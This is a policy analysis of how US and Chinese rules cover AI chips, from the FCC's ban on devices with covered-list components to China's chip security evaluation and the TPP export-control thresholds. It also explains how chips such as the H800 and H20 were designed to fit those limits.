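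The FCC mainly argues that the Communications Act lets it regulate radio-frequency devices in the public interest, and that courts have accepted national security as part of the public interest. The decisions it cites support the general point, but they concerned subsidies and carriers' permission to operate, not computer parts. The FCC also relies on its power to regulate the "external effects" of radio apparatus, which it reads as including effects on national security. That reading seems a stretch, since the phrase appears beside a reference to the purity and sharpness of emissions. The FCC also argues that phone companies have a legal duty to prevent unauthorised interception, which insecure equipment could make harder to meet.

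The threshold of 9,000 pulses per second corresponds to nine kilohertz, the lowest frequency at which the FCC regulates interference, so the agency can say that every component under the rule is also a possible source of interference. On this theory, its authority over a chip still comes from radio emissions, even though the reason for the ban is unrelated to them.

#### The objection that the term is vague

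Several trade groups told the FCC that "logic-bearing hardware" was too vague. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, said companies would not be able to tell which equipment the rule barred. Garmin, the navigation company, asked for clear rules identifying the components.

The FCC declined to list individual components. It said its new definition was detailed and written in terms the industry had used for years, and that its engineering office could settle doubtful cases. This is a decent answer to the charge of vagueness, because a manufacturer can find out whether a part has a clock and uses digital techniques.

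Another complaint was that the rule is too broad, and the definition does less to address it. CTIA wanted the rule to cover only components that can redirect or read users' data. The FCC replied that a bad chip could do harm without touching the data, for example by lying dormant in an encryption device or by producing power surges that disrupt communications. The FCC did reject some proposals to broaden the rule, so it does not cover software or firmware, or components from every company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, though the FCC may reconsider both.

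The agency put the one-time cost of the whole order at no more than $300 million. About $287 million of that is for online marketplaces to display FCC identification numbers, which the order also requires. The agency gave no separate figure for redesigning products, reasoning that listed companies have a small share of the American market and many manufacturers have already stopped buying from them.

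#### The first refusals

On 22 October 2026, nine days after the rule took effect, the FCC announced that it had blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter, but it did not name the products. Reuters' *US blocks two devices with Chinese-made surveillance chips* reports that both contained chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. According to The Vanguard USA's *FCC blocks two devices over Huawei unit HiSilicon's chip*, the agency cited HiSilicon's advertising, which described the chip as designed for surveillance and able to detect faces.

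Tom's Hardware's *FCC issues first bans under new chip-level rule* identifies the part as the Hi3516CV610, a camera chip with a built-in neural processing unit, a circuit for running AI models. The FCC could act under the rule because HiSilicon had made the chip and the FCC would have refused the same device from Huawei. It did not need to show that the AI functions were dangerous or that the chip had sent anything to China.

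An honest manufacturer could miss such a part because the list covers subsidiaries and affiliates of the named companies, and according to Legal 500, there is no complete register of those that make components. The list of affiliates that Huawei filed in 2023 left out HiSilicon, which was the reason for both refusals.

Enforcement also depends largely on what applicants tell the FCC. The agency has proposed that they submit a bill of materials naming every component, its producer and its place of production. It estimates that the hardware part could cost up to $10,000 per product. To justify the proposal, the FCC described a drone case from July 2026. It suspected Odyssey Robot of falsely claiming American production only because the company had volunteered the name of an assembler, which then denied doing the work.

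### A server with Huawei's Ascend accelerators

Suppose an American company builds a server around Ascend accelerators, Huawei's main AI chips. An accelerator is a logic-bearing component because it is an integrated circuit with a fast clock. HiSilicon designs the Ascend line, and the FCC has already treated HiSilicon as a listed company. HiSilicon would probably count as a producer even if a separate foundry had made the silicon, because the FCC considers a component "produced" by a company that has substantial control over its design.

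It is unclear whether the FCC would refuse to approve the same server if Huawei had built it. Huawei's entry on the FCC list covers "telecommunications equipment" but does not define the term. An AI server has fast network connections, but its purpose is to compute.

Some of the July order supports a narrow reading. The FCC wrote that it was restricting only components in "communications equipment requiring FCC authorization", partly to avoid covering parts too far removed from the original security findings. A manufacturer could fairly argue that a machine for training models is not communications equipment.

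However, the FCC has generally read the entry broadly. It treats Huawei's video surveillance equipment as covered too, and it has now refused a dashboard camera. In the July order it cited, with apparent approval, two commenters who thought the risks were especially high in data centres. A refusal therefore seems somewhat more likely than not, but the text is not conclusive.

The same accelerator would clearly be unacceptable in a router or a mobile phone mast. The status of a general-purpose chip therefore depends on the machine it is installed in, and the rule is least clear about the type of machine in which people most often use this accelerator.

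An official might never consider whether the American company's server is telecommunications equipment. The component ban applies to supplier's declarations as well as certificates, but an ordinary server needs only a declaration, so the company would have to decide for itself and would send the FCC nothing. If Huawei built an identical server, it would have to apply for certification, and a certification body would have to consider the question. The FCC has proposed making suppliers register products that need only a declaration, which would at least make it aware that such a server existed.

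A server with an accelerator from Alibaba or Biren, another Chinese designer, would probably not raise the issue, because neither company seems to be on the list. One commenter asked the FCC to add the three chip manufacturers that Section 5949 keeps out of federal purchasing, but the agency said it could not add anyone to the list on its own initiative. If a security agency made a determination about communications equipment from those companies, the FCC would refuse any such equipment containing their chips.

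### Makers barred only for certain uses

The Covered List treats three Chinese companies differently from Huawei. Hikvision and Dahua make security cameras, and Hytera makes two-way radios. The list includes their equipment only "to the extent" that people use it for public safety, the security of government buildings, the surveillance of critical infrastructure, or other national security purposes.

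A camera's use, like an accelerator's, depends on the buyer. The same model can be used to monitor a corner shop or a power station. In 2022 the FCC dealt with this by refusing to authorise any new video surveillance or telecommunications equipment from the three companies until the full Commission had approved a compliance plan for each. The plan has to show how the company will prevent anyone from marketing or selling its equipment for the prohibited purposes. After that, the company could get new models authorised for other uses.

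Hikvision and Dahua challenged the order, and in April 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban itself in *Hikvision v. FCC*. The Record's *Court upholds FCC right to ban tech from Chinese-owned telecom companies* reports that the judges found the ban proper under the Secure Equipment Act. Communications Daily's *D.C. Circuit Remands Part of 2022 Gear Order to FCC* (2024) calls the result a partial victory for the companies, because the judges rejected the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure as too broad.

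The FCC's definition covered anything "connected to" sixteen sectors of the economy, including food and agriculture. The judges found it implausible that every system connected to the food sector was critical to national security. They cancelled the definition and told the agency to write and justify a new one.

The FCC took until July 2026 to issue a new definition, which covers systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. For guidance, the FCC refers companies to the same sixteen sectors and to 55 "national critical functions" published by the Department of Homeland Security. Hikvision had proposed a fixed list of ten kinds of system, which would have been much easier for a camera dealer to apply. The FCC rejected the list because it left out vital systems in areas such as communications and health care.

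The FCC would not approve any plan without a definition, and it reported that it had approved none as of 26 June 2026. As a result, a ban on certain uses had in effect blocked every new model for more than three and a half years.

The component rule extends the same arrangement to other manufacturers. A company that puts a Hikvision chip in its own security camera cannot get the camera authorised until the FCC approves Hikvision's plan, which the company cannot write itself.

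The June notice is less strict about older models, which dealers may still import and sell for uses that are not on the prohibited list. This leaves the dealer to find out how the customer intends to use them. An installer who fits cameras at a power station will almost certainly know. A company selling accelerators to a cloud provider would find this much harder to establish, since the provider may rent them to a different customer every day.

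### China's "secure and reliable" evaluation

China has an official evaluation programme that covers AI chips by name. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center leads the programme, and on 26 May 2026 it published the first results for a new category, "AI training and inference chips", jointly with another state body, the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Center. The programme already covered computers, servers, operating systems and databases (Li, 2026, *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*).

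Nine chips from seven makers passed:

| Maker | Chips |
|---|---|
| Huawei (HiSilicon) | Ascend 310, Ascend 910 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | Zhenwu M530, Zhenwu M890 |
| Biren | Biren 166 |
| Hygon | DCU-3G |
| Iluvatar CoreX | KCC-V100X |
| MetaX | MXC600 |
| Moore Threads | PH100 |

All nine chips received Level I. No AI chip had a higher level at the time, according to DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement*. The results are valid for three years.

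The evaluators judge the developer as well as the chip. MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026) lists criteria including core technologies, security safeguards and long-term sustainability. The assessment covers the chip from design and manufacturing to supply and maintenance. A chip with good security could presumably still do badly if its developer might be unable to keep supplying it. Continued supply is a sensible concern for a government whose chipmakers face American export controls, but it is separate from whether the chip contains a hidden function.

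A chip that is not on the list can still be sold in China. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* describes the list as effectively a catalogue for government agencies, centrally owned state companies and other bodies that have to replace Western technology. Private companies can buy other chips, but the organisations that use the list are important enough buyers that being listed is valuable to a chipmaker. Chinese firms supplied about 41% of the country's AI GPUs in 2025, and foreign firms supplied the rest.

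Three well-known chip designers, Cambricon, Enflame and Baidu's Kunlunxin, are not on the list. An anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that companies choose whether to submit their chips, so a company missing from the list has not necessarily failed a test. Cambricon had been on a separate state procurement list the previous December.

### The maker, the chip or both

The American rules and the Chinese evaluation both deal with security, but they examine different things.

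| | What decides the outcome | Security tests on the chip | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US entries for named companies | The maker, the type of device and sometimes its use | None | No new authorisation, so no import or sale of new models |
| US component rule | The maker of a digital component and the type of device around it | None | The same |
| US entries for foreign-made classes | The type of device and where its maker produces it | None, though officials may review the supply chain for a conditional approval | The same, unless officials grant an exemption |
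| China's evaluation | The chip and its developer | Yes, under a national set of requirements | Access to government and state buyers for three years |

China's evaluators have approved the Ascend 910 for some of the country's most sensitive buyers, but in the United States, the chip's presence in a new router would be enough to keep the router off the market. The two governments could reach these opposite decisions even if they agreed about everything inside the chip, because each would rather its own institutions did not depend on hardware that the other might control.

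Judging a chip by its maker costs little and does not require a laboratory that can find a malicious circuit among billions of transistors. However, the FCC will refuse a router over a harmless HiSilicon chip, while the component rule would not stop a router with a compromised chip from an unlisted company. The Chinese method could in principle catch the compromised chip if its tests are good enough. But it costs more per product, which is easier to accept for nine accelerators than for the many thousands of devices that go through the FCC's system.

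## Deciding which chips are covered when their uses are not fixed

An inspector could not apply a rule on "hardware intended for AI" just by examining chips, because a chip's intended use is not a physical property. An accelerator multiplies numbers and adds up the results, trillions of times a second. Language models, weather forecasts and the lighting in animated films all need a lot of this arithmetic, and the owner chooses between them by loading different software.

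The history of GPUs makes it harder to decide which chips to cover. GPUs began as graphics processors, as Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* explains, and became valuable for AI because they can work on many pieces of data at once. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto used two ordinary gaming cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition program that started much of the current interest in AI.

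A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, memory and connections to other chips, but these all matter for physics simulations as well as AI. A chip's design gives some evidence of its intended use. NVIDIA's B300 is much slower than the earlier B200 at the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations often need, and faster at the 4-bit arithmetic that many AI models can tolerate. This suggests that NVIDIA expected most customers to use the B300 for AI, but they can still use it for other work.

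Lawmakers and standards committees have faced this problem before, with laboratory equipment, music players, large servers and car parts. In each case they chose a question that somebody could answer instead of asking how people would use the product.

### Designed or marketed for data centres

US export rules cover chips based on both their speed and what their suppliers designed and marketed them for. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security widened its chip controls because some chips outside the original limits were still useful for training advanced AI. The wider controls were bound to cover some gaming cards, so *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) exempted chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. The agency wanted to keep the controls from covering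 more and more of these chips over time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the thresholds as they stood in February 2025. A chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. A second category covers chips with somewhat lower TPP or performance density.

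The table applies these thresholds to four NVIDIA products, with approximate figures worked out from the company's published speeds.

| Product | Sold for | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 4070 Ti | Games | 2,600 | 8.7 | Exempt |
| L4 | Data centres | 1,900 | 6.6 | Strictest category |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | Games | 5,300 | 8.7 | Strictest category, with an easier route to export |
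| H100 | Data centres | 15,800 | 19 | Strictest category |

The RTX 4070 Ti and the L4 use the same die design. The gaming card is the faster of the two, yet only the L4 needs a licence, because NVIDIA sells it for servers. (Read literally, the exemption might not cover a die that NVIDIA designed for both markets, but exporters seem to apply it to the finished product.)

The easier route for the RTX 4090 under the 2023 rule was a licence exception. An exporter had to notify the agency before sending such a card to China, and officials had 25 days to review the notice. Data-centre chips in the second category could use the same exception.

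An ordinary desktop processor does far too little matrix arithmetic to reach any of these thresholds. Server processors are getting closer, because Intel has been building matrix circuits into its Xeon line since 2023. The rule lists GPUs, neural processors, vision processors and several other types, and applies the same limits to all of them, whatever the supplier calls the product.

#### Who escapes, and who gets caught by mistake

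Buyers can get around the rule most easily by ignoring the advertising. NVIDIA's licence for its gaming drivers has prohibited most data-centre use since 2017, but a buyer who breaks the licence does not change what NVIDIA designed or marketed the card for. In late 2023, workshops in China were taking apart RTX 4090 gaming cards and rebuilding them to fit AI servers.

A supplier could also present a server chip as something else. The rule makes this harder because it covers any chip designed for data centres, even one advertised only for video games. But it is much harder to prove what a company designed a chip for than how it advertised it.

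The rule also applies to some harmless buyers. NVIDIA advertises the L4 for processing video as well as for AI, so a streaming company that only wants to convert films between formats needs the same licence as an AI developer.

A defender of the rule would probably reply that a limit based on speed and density alone would be worse, because it would cover millions of gaming cards, most of which are in fact used for games. The cap at 4,800 also limits how much anyone can gain from a misleading label, much as both classes of computer must meet some emissions limit. I think the best feature of the rule's design is that it uses advertising to classify only the doubtful cases and speed to classify the rest.

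#### A foundry cannot read the brochure

A foundry often receives a chip's design file long before the chip is advertised, so it may not know what the chip is for. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a presumption that an advanced chip is controlled, to give foundries "objective, bright-line rules" for spotting risky orders. The presumption covers the chip's purpose as well as its speed.

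One way to overcome the presumption was for the foundry or an approved packaging firm to attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors, provided that it had packaged the chip outside China and certain other countries. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry could estimate the number by multiplying the transistor density of its manufacturing process by the area of the die. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, for example, a die of 250 square millimetres would have about 25 billion and fall below the limit.

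Transistors are easy to count, but the count is a poor guide to a chip's purpose. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip, has 92 billion transistors. Such a chip can avoid coverage only by the other route, a datasheet from a designer whom the agency has approved or authorised.

In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still described three ways to overcome the presumption. The November rule reduced them, according to Holland & Knight, and designers headquartered in some countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as "authorised" and need full approval. The test began with a chip's purpose, but for a foundry it now depends largely on who designed the chip.

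### General-purpose articles in medical device law

American law defines a medical device mainly by its intended use, but many things in a hospital have more than one use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies that make medical devices to register with it, and eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments* lists who is exempt. One exemption covers makers of components that go into another company's device. Another covers makers of "general purpose articles", such as chemical reagents or laboratory equipment, if trained people generally know their uses and the maker does not label or promote them for medical uses.

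These exemptions only concern registration, but they show how the system divides responsibility. A company that sells a laboratory instrument for general use is exempt. If it labels the same instrument for a specific medical use, the instrument becomes a medical device. It falls in the lowest-risk class, so the company usually doesn't have to notify the FDA before selling it.

In 2018 the FDA authorised an app that uses the Apple Watch's electrical sensor to record a heart rhythm. The FDA treated the app as the medical device, and did not treat the watch, a computer, as a medical product merely because it could run such an app.

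This approach would treat a gaming card, a data-centre accelerator and an ordinary processor alike. If a manufacturer builds any of them into a hospital scanner, that manufacturer is responsible for the whole scanner, and the chipmaker need not be involved. An equivalent rule for AI would exempt all three unless the supplier promoted them for AI.

At present that rule would cover nearly every data-centre accelerator, because suppliers advertise their chips heavily for AI. They do so partly because the advertising adds no regulatory burden. If it meant months of testing, a supplier could start selling the chips as "parallel processors" to the same customers, who already know what they can do. The FDA has some protection against this because it may also consider a product's design and how the company distributes it. The rule could also cover a harmless product from a small company that mentions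 AI in passing.

The case for the medical exemptions is that without them the FDA would have to deal with the makers of every screw, cable and processor in a hospital, and that patients are still protected because another company is responsible for the finished device. The second reason applies poorly to AI chips, because a company that trains a dangerous model on bought chips may never sell a finished product, so there may be no later approval to rely on.

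### Primary purpose and the Rio music player

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is an unusually close precedent because it required manufacturers to build a control feature into consumer electronics. Record companies feared digital recorders because they can make perfect copies of copies. Internet Library explains that each "digital audio recording device" had to include the Serial Copy Management System, which controls second-generation copying, or an equivalent. A royalty was also due on every device sold in the United States or imported.

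The Act covered a device if its recording function was "designed or marketed for the primary purpose" of making audio copies for private use. A digital tape deck clearly met this test, but it was much less clear whether the Rio did. The Rio, a portable player that Diamond Multimedia launched in 1998, played music files that its owner had copied from a personal computer.

The RIAA, the record industry's trade association, sued to stop Diamond from making and selling the Rio. The trial court thought that the Act covered the Rio but refused to block sales, partly because royalties could make up for any harm. The appeal court held that the Act did not cover the Rio, in an opinion by Judge O'Scannlain, *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999).

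Its reasoning depended on what the Rio copied from. The Act covered only devices that could reproduce a "digital music recording", either directly or from a transmission. The Act excludes from that term any object in which computer programs are fixed, as quoted in the Judicial Yuan's *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia*, a digest by Taiwan's judicial authority. A hard drive contains programs, so a hard drive full of music was not a digital music recording. The Rio could copy only from a hard drive, so the Act did not cover it.

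The court added that computers fell outside the Act because recording music is not their primary purpose. The RIAA objected that any manufacturer could then avoid the Act by sending the music through a computer first. The judges accepted that this might be true, and replied that Congress seemed to have intended the loophole.

The objection proved sound. People ended up doing most of their digital copying on computers, while the copy controls applied to tape decks and a few other machines that relatively few people bought. A primary-purpose test works well only until a general-purpose machine can do the specialised machine's job well enough.

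The test would sort today's chips fairly sensibly. A gaming card is primarily for games and an ordinary processor is for nearly everything, so both would be exempt. NVIDIA's B300 would be covered because it is primarily for AI, which its weak 64-bit arithmetic would help a regulator prove.

AMD's MI300A would be a harder case. It combines GPU and CPU circuits in one package and powers El Capitan, a US government supercomputer built mainly for nuclear weapons simulations, but it can also train AI models. If a regulator classed it as a scientific chip, an AI company could buy it without a certificate. Classing it as an AI chip would make physics laboratories pay for a certification irrelevant to their work. A supplier who wanted the scientific exemption could design more products like it.

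Congress had a decent reason to accept the loophole in 1992. Covering computers would have imposed copy controls and royalties on millions of people who wanted a machine for spreadsheets. That argument still applies fully to gaming cards, but it is weaker for data-centre accelerators, which are few and expensive and go mostly to large companies.

### Counting processors and memory

China has a certification rule for large servers that does not depend on their purpose or how they are advertised. *关于调整《网络关键设备和网络安全专用产品目录》的公告*, a notice issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other authorities on 3 July 2023, includes a rack server in its catalogue of critical network equipment if the server has at least eight CPUs, at least 14 cores per CPU and at least 256 gigabytes of memory. The catalogue sets similar limits for routers, network switches and industrial controllers. It replaced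 a 2017 list that had the same figures for servers.

Under China's Cybersecurity Law, equipment in the catalogue must pass security certification or testing by a qualified body before it is sold. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于调整网络安全专用产品安全管理有关事项的公告* (2023) repeats this requirement for dedicated security products, the other half of the catalogue, and aims to spare their makers from going through both procedures. When the catalogue changed, *关于修订网络关键设备和网络安全专用产品安全认证实施规则的公告* (2023), issued by China's certification authority, CNCA, let existing certificates stand until they expired or the product or standard changed.

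The thresholds produce odd results for AI hardware. Lenovo's ThinkSystem SR950, a server for large databases, would need certification when fitted with its maximum of eight CPUs. NVIDIA's DGX B300, one of the most powerful AI servers on the market, appears to fall outside the catalogue because it has only two CPUs. Its eight GPUs do almost all of the AI work, but they don't count as CPUs.

Whether a rack is covered depends on what counts as the server. The GB300 NVL72 has 36 CPUs with 72 cores each, far above the limit if the whole rack is one server. Each tray has only two CPUs, so the equipment is exempt if each tray is a separate server. The catalogue also excludes components sold on their own, such as gaming cards, accelerators and processors.

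The catalogue can still be a good rule for network security, its intended purpose, because a failure in a big database server can disrupt a bank whether or not the server runs AI. But it shows how a capacity list goes wrong when people apply it to a technology it was not written for. Fourteen cores was a lot in 2017 but is ordinary now, and the catalogue omits the component that matters most for AI.

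A capacity list is also easy to avoid if its threshold applies to each machine separately. A manufacturer can sell two servers with four CPUs each, instead of one with eight, and let the customer connect them. And the list wrongly covers large servers whose owners use them for something trivial.

The argument for such lists is that regulators can apply them without judging a manufacturer's intentions or marketing. A customs officer can count processors, and a manufacturer knows before it starts building whether the product will need a certificate. Regulators can also choose more relevant quantities, which describe the part of the machine that does the AI work. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) opened case-by-case licensing for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X.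 A certification rule with a TPP limit of 4,800 and no exemption for gaming would cover the H100 and leave out most ordinary processors, but it would also cover the RTX 4090, a consumer gaming card.

### Certifying a chip for an assumed use

Chips for cars raise a similar problem, because the chipmaker often does not know which car a chip will end up in. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, lets the chipmaker develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". The chipmaker writes down what it assumes the chip will do in the car and what the rest of the car will do if the chip fails. It works out safety requirements from those assumptions, then designs the chip to meet them and tests that it does.

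The integrator, the company that builds the chip into a vehicle system, must then check the chipmaker's assumptions against the real design. If the chipmaker assumed that another component would take over within 50 milliseconds of an error signal, but the car needs 100, the integrator cannot rely on the chipmaker's evidence as it stands. It has to change the car, get the chip changed or show that the difference is harmless.

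The German testing company TÜV SÜD assessed NVIDIA's Xavier, an AI chip for self-driving and driver assistance, under this standard. It found that the chip's protection against random hardware faults met level C and that its development process met level D, the strictest of four levels. NVIDIA also sold Xavier in modules for robots. The assessment does not show that a robot containing the chip is safe, because the robot's designer may not have made the assumptions that the assessment relied on.

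Under this approach, nobody has to decide whether a product is an AI chip. A gaming card, an accelerator or an ordinary processor needs no safety evidence to run a game or a spreadsheet, but any of them would need a lot of it to control the brakes.

A certificate for data-centre accelerators could likewise be based on the assumption that the owner keeps the chips in a guarded building, links no more than a set number together and checks the identity of anyone who rents them. Before switching the machines on, the data-centre operator would have to confirm that these conditions held.

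A carmaker has reason to check its brakes honestly, because it wants them to work, needs approval for the vehicle, and faces recalls and lawsuits if they fail. An AI developer who plans to break the conditions has no such reason to check them honestly, so an outside inspector would have to visit, and most of the protection would then come from the inspection. Brakes also serve the same purpose for the life of the car, while an accelerator's use can change every hour. Some harmless users would also struggle to meet the conditions, such as a university department that cannot afford guards.

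Even so, this approach has an advantage over the others because the certificate states what nobody has checked. The approach also gives the remaining work to the operator, the first in the chain who can know how the chip will be used.

### Why the EU AI Act does not certify chips

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems and to general-purpose models, whatever hardware they run on. A system is high-risk mainly because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component in a product that already needs outside assessment. The Act defines that purpose by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The test still relies on the provider's claims, but they are easier to check for a finished recruitment program because it has far fewer uses than a chip.

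General-purpose models do not have a fixed purpose either, and for them the Act relies on capability, which it presumes to be high once training passes the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That total does not belong to any particular chip. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 16-bit precision, and might achieve 40% of that in a real training run. One chip would therefore need

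10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds,

or nearly 800 years. Ten thousand of them would need about a month. The chips in the two cases are identical, so testing one could not show whether it was going to help train such a model.

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to describe the hardware the system is meant to run on, and the provider of a general-purpose model to record the computing resources used in training. Anyone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, much as an integrator becomes responsible for using a car part outside its assumed conditions.

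The obvious weakness of this approach is that it depends on the authorities finding out about the model. A developer who trains one in secret will already have bought the chips without needing anyone's approval.

The American licence rule of November 2026 also regulates use, but does so through the hardware. It applies to data centres that provide companies from China and certain other countries with more than 12 million TPP of remote computing, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Holland & Knight note an exemption for computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or content to users, if the parties file a report. An exporter must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to supply it, the exporter is presumed to have known about the restricted use.

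National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the data centre later starts providing this kind of access. The rule can therefore cover a change of use that a certifier could not have predicted at the point of sale.

The new rule still depends on the older definition of an advanced chip. If the exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centres survives in its 2025 form, a company could fill a data centre with gaming cards below the 4,800 limit and rent them to Chinese customers, apparently without needing a licence under the new rule.

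## Testing a chip against a performance limit

A government can limit how fast a chip is even when it cannot know how the buyer will use it. The United States does this with total processing performance (TPP), and since January 2026 it has required an independent laboratory to test certain AI chips before they are exported to China. This testing requirement appears to be the closest any country has come to mandatory third-party testing of AI accelerators.

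### How to work out TPP

Most of the arithmetic in AI is a single step that the chip repeats an enormous number of times: it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate computation and write it D = A × B + C. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines TPP by how fast a chip can do it:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. The TPP formula doubles this number because the industry conventionally counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the speed on the chip's data sheet. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip contains several processing units, the exporter calculates a TPP for each and adds them.

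Multiplying by the bit length puts arithmetic at different precisions on one scale. A chip can often handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so both may give the same TPP. A TPP of 4,800, for example, corresponds to 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the results differ, the highest one counts as the chip's TPP.

Data sheets often give two speeds for the same arithmetic. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) explains that the "dense" figure is the true speed of the hardware, while the higher "sparse" figure relies on a thinned-out model, in which the chip can skip many multiplications. Thinning out a model takes extra effort in training and tends to make it less accurate. TPP uses the dense figure.

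For the H200, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. The dense speed is half that, so the TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Someone who mistakenly used the sparse figure would get 31,664 and conclude that the chip was far above the January 2026 limit of 21,000.

AMD gives both speeds for its MI325X. The dense one is 2,614.9 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the TPP is

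2,614.9 × 8 ≈ 20,919.

People usually report the figure as 20,800, probably because AMD's *A New Standard in AI Performance* rounds the speed to 2.6 petaflops, or 2,600 trillion operations a second. The small difference matters because the unrounded figure is only 81 points, or about 0.4%, below the limit.

The January 2026 rule also limits memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the chip and its memory. The total includes high-bandwidth memory inside the package and any separate memory chips on the board. The rule does not limit interconnect bandwidth, the total rate at which data can enter and leave the package by other routes, mainly links to other accelerators and to the server's main processor. However, if the exporter leaves a connection to memory out of the interconnect figure, it must include that connection in the memory figure.

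| | H200 | MI325X | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 20,919 | Below 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,800 | 6,000 | Below 6,500 |
| Memory in the package (GB) | 141 | 256 | None |
| Links to other accelerators (GB/s) | 900 | 896 | None |

Both chips pass, and the limits seem to have been set to fit them. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, describes the rule as relatively narrowly tailored to these two products.

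### Chips designed to fit the limits

TPP measures how fast a chip could calculate if its data always arrived on time. NVIDIA's older H100 has the same peak speed as the H200 and therefore the same TPP. But the H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, and NVIDIA lists its memory bandwidth as 3,350 gigabytes a second.

The difference in memory speed matters most when a language model is generating text. For each new token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. The H100 can read that much about 48 times a second and the H200 about 69 times, so the H200 can generate text for a single user about 40% faster, even though it calculates no faster.

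A chip can also serve many users at once, producing a token for each of them every time it reads the model's parameters. Each user requires extra memory, and the H100 has little left once it has loaded a 70-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA advertises the H200 as 1.9 times as fast as the H100 on a model of that size, in a comparison where the H200 handled 32 requests at a time and the H100 handled eight.

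Interconnect bandwidth matters most in training, because developers split a large model across thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. If the links are too slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting.

NVIDIA has designed several chips for China to stay within the limits on whichever of these quantities the rules covered at the time. The table gives approximate figures from the company's published specifications, with the full-performance A100 and H100 for comparison.

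| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links to other accelerators (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,000 | 600 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 2,000 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |

The first chip limits took effect in October 2022. They covered a chip only if it reached 4,800 on an early version of TPP and had an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA reduced the interconnect bandwidth of the A100 and H100 below that threshold and sold the results as the A800 and H800. The H800 was therefore legal to export, even though it had more than three times the threshold for computing power. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

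When the Bureau of Industry and Security widened its controls a year later, it dropped the interconnect threshold from the main control, so slower links no longer exempted a chip from it. It also added thresholds for performance density (total processing performance, or TPP, relative to die area) to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips that each fell below the limit.

NVIDIA then designed the H20. The new rules covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more if their performance density was at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their density was at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly avoided both limits. It has about 15% of the H100's TPP but nearly 20% more memory bandwidth, so it runs trained models well. The US government stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t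 sold a single H200 to China*.

These chips are strong evidence that one or two numbers are a poor measure of a chip's usefulness for AI. A supplier will cut whatever the rule limits and keep or improve the rest. Such a rule may still be of some use to the regulator, since the H20 was much worse than the H100 for training.

Regulators had trouble measuring computer performance long before AI chips. Until 2006 the United States used a measure called composite theoretical performance. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) reports that an interagency group abandoned it because it could not keep up with computer design and gave cheap off-the-shelf systems the same weight as specialised supercomputers. The replacement counted only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI later made arithmetic on much shorter numbers valuable, so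 the government needed another measure.

The January 2026 rule makes it harder to design a chip to fit a performance limit. It applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the agency issued it. For each chip, the total computing power an exporter ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China has no American shipments, so its supplier could not export any. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* notes that the rule excludes the leading suppliers' China-only models.

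### The rule of January 2026

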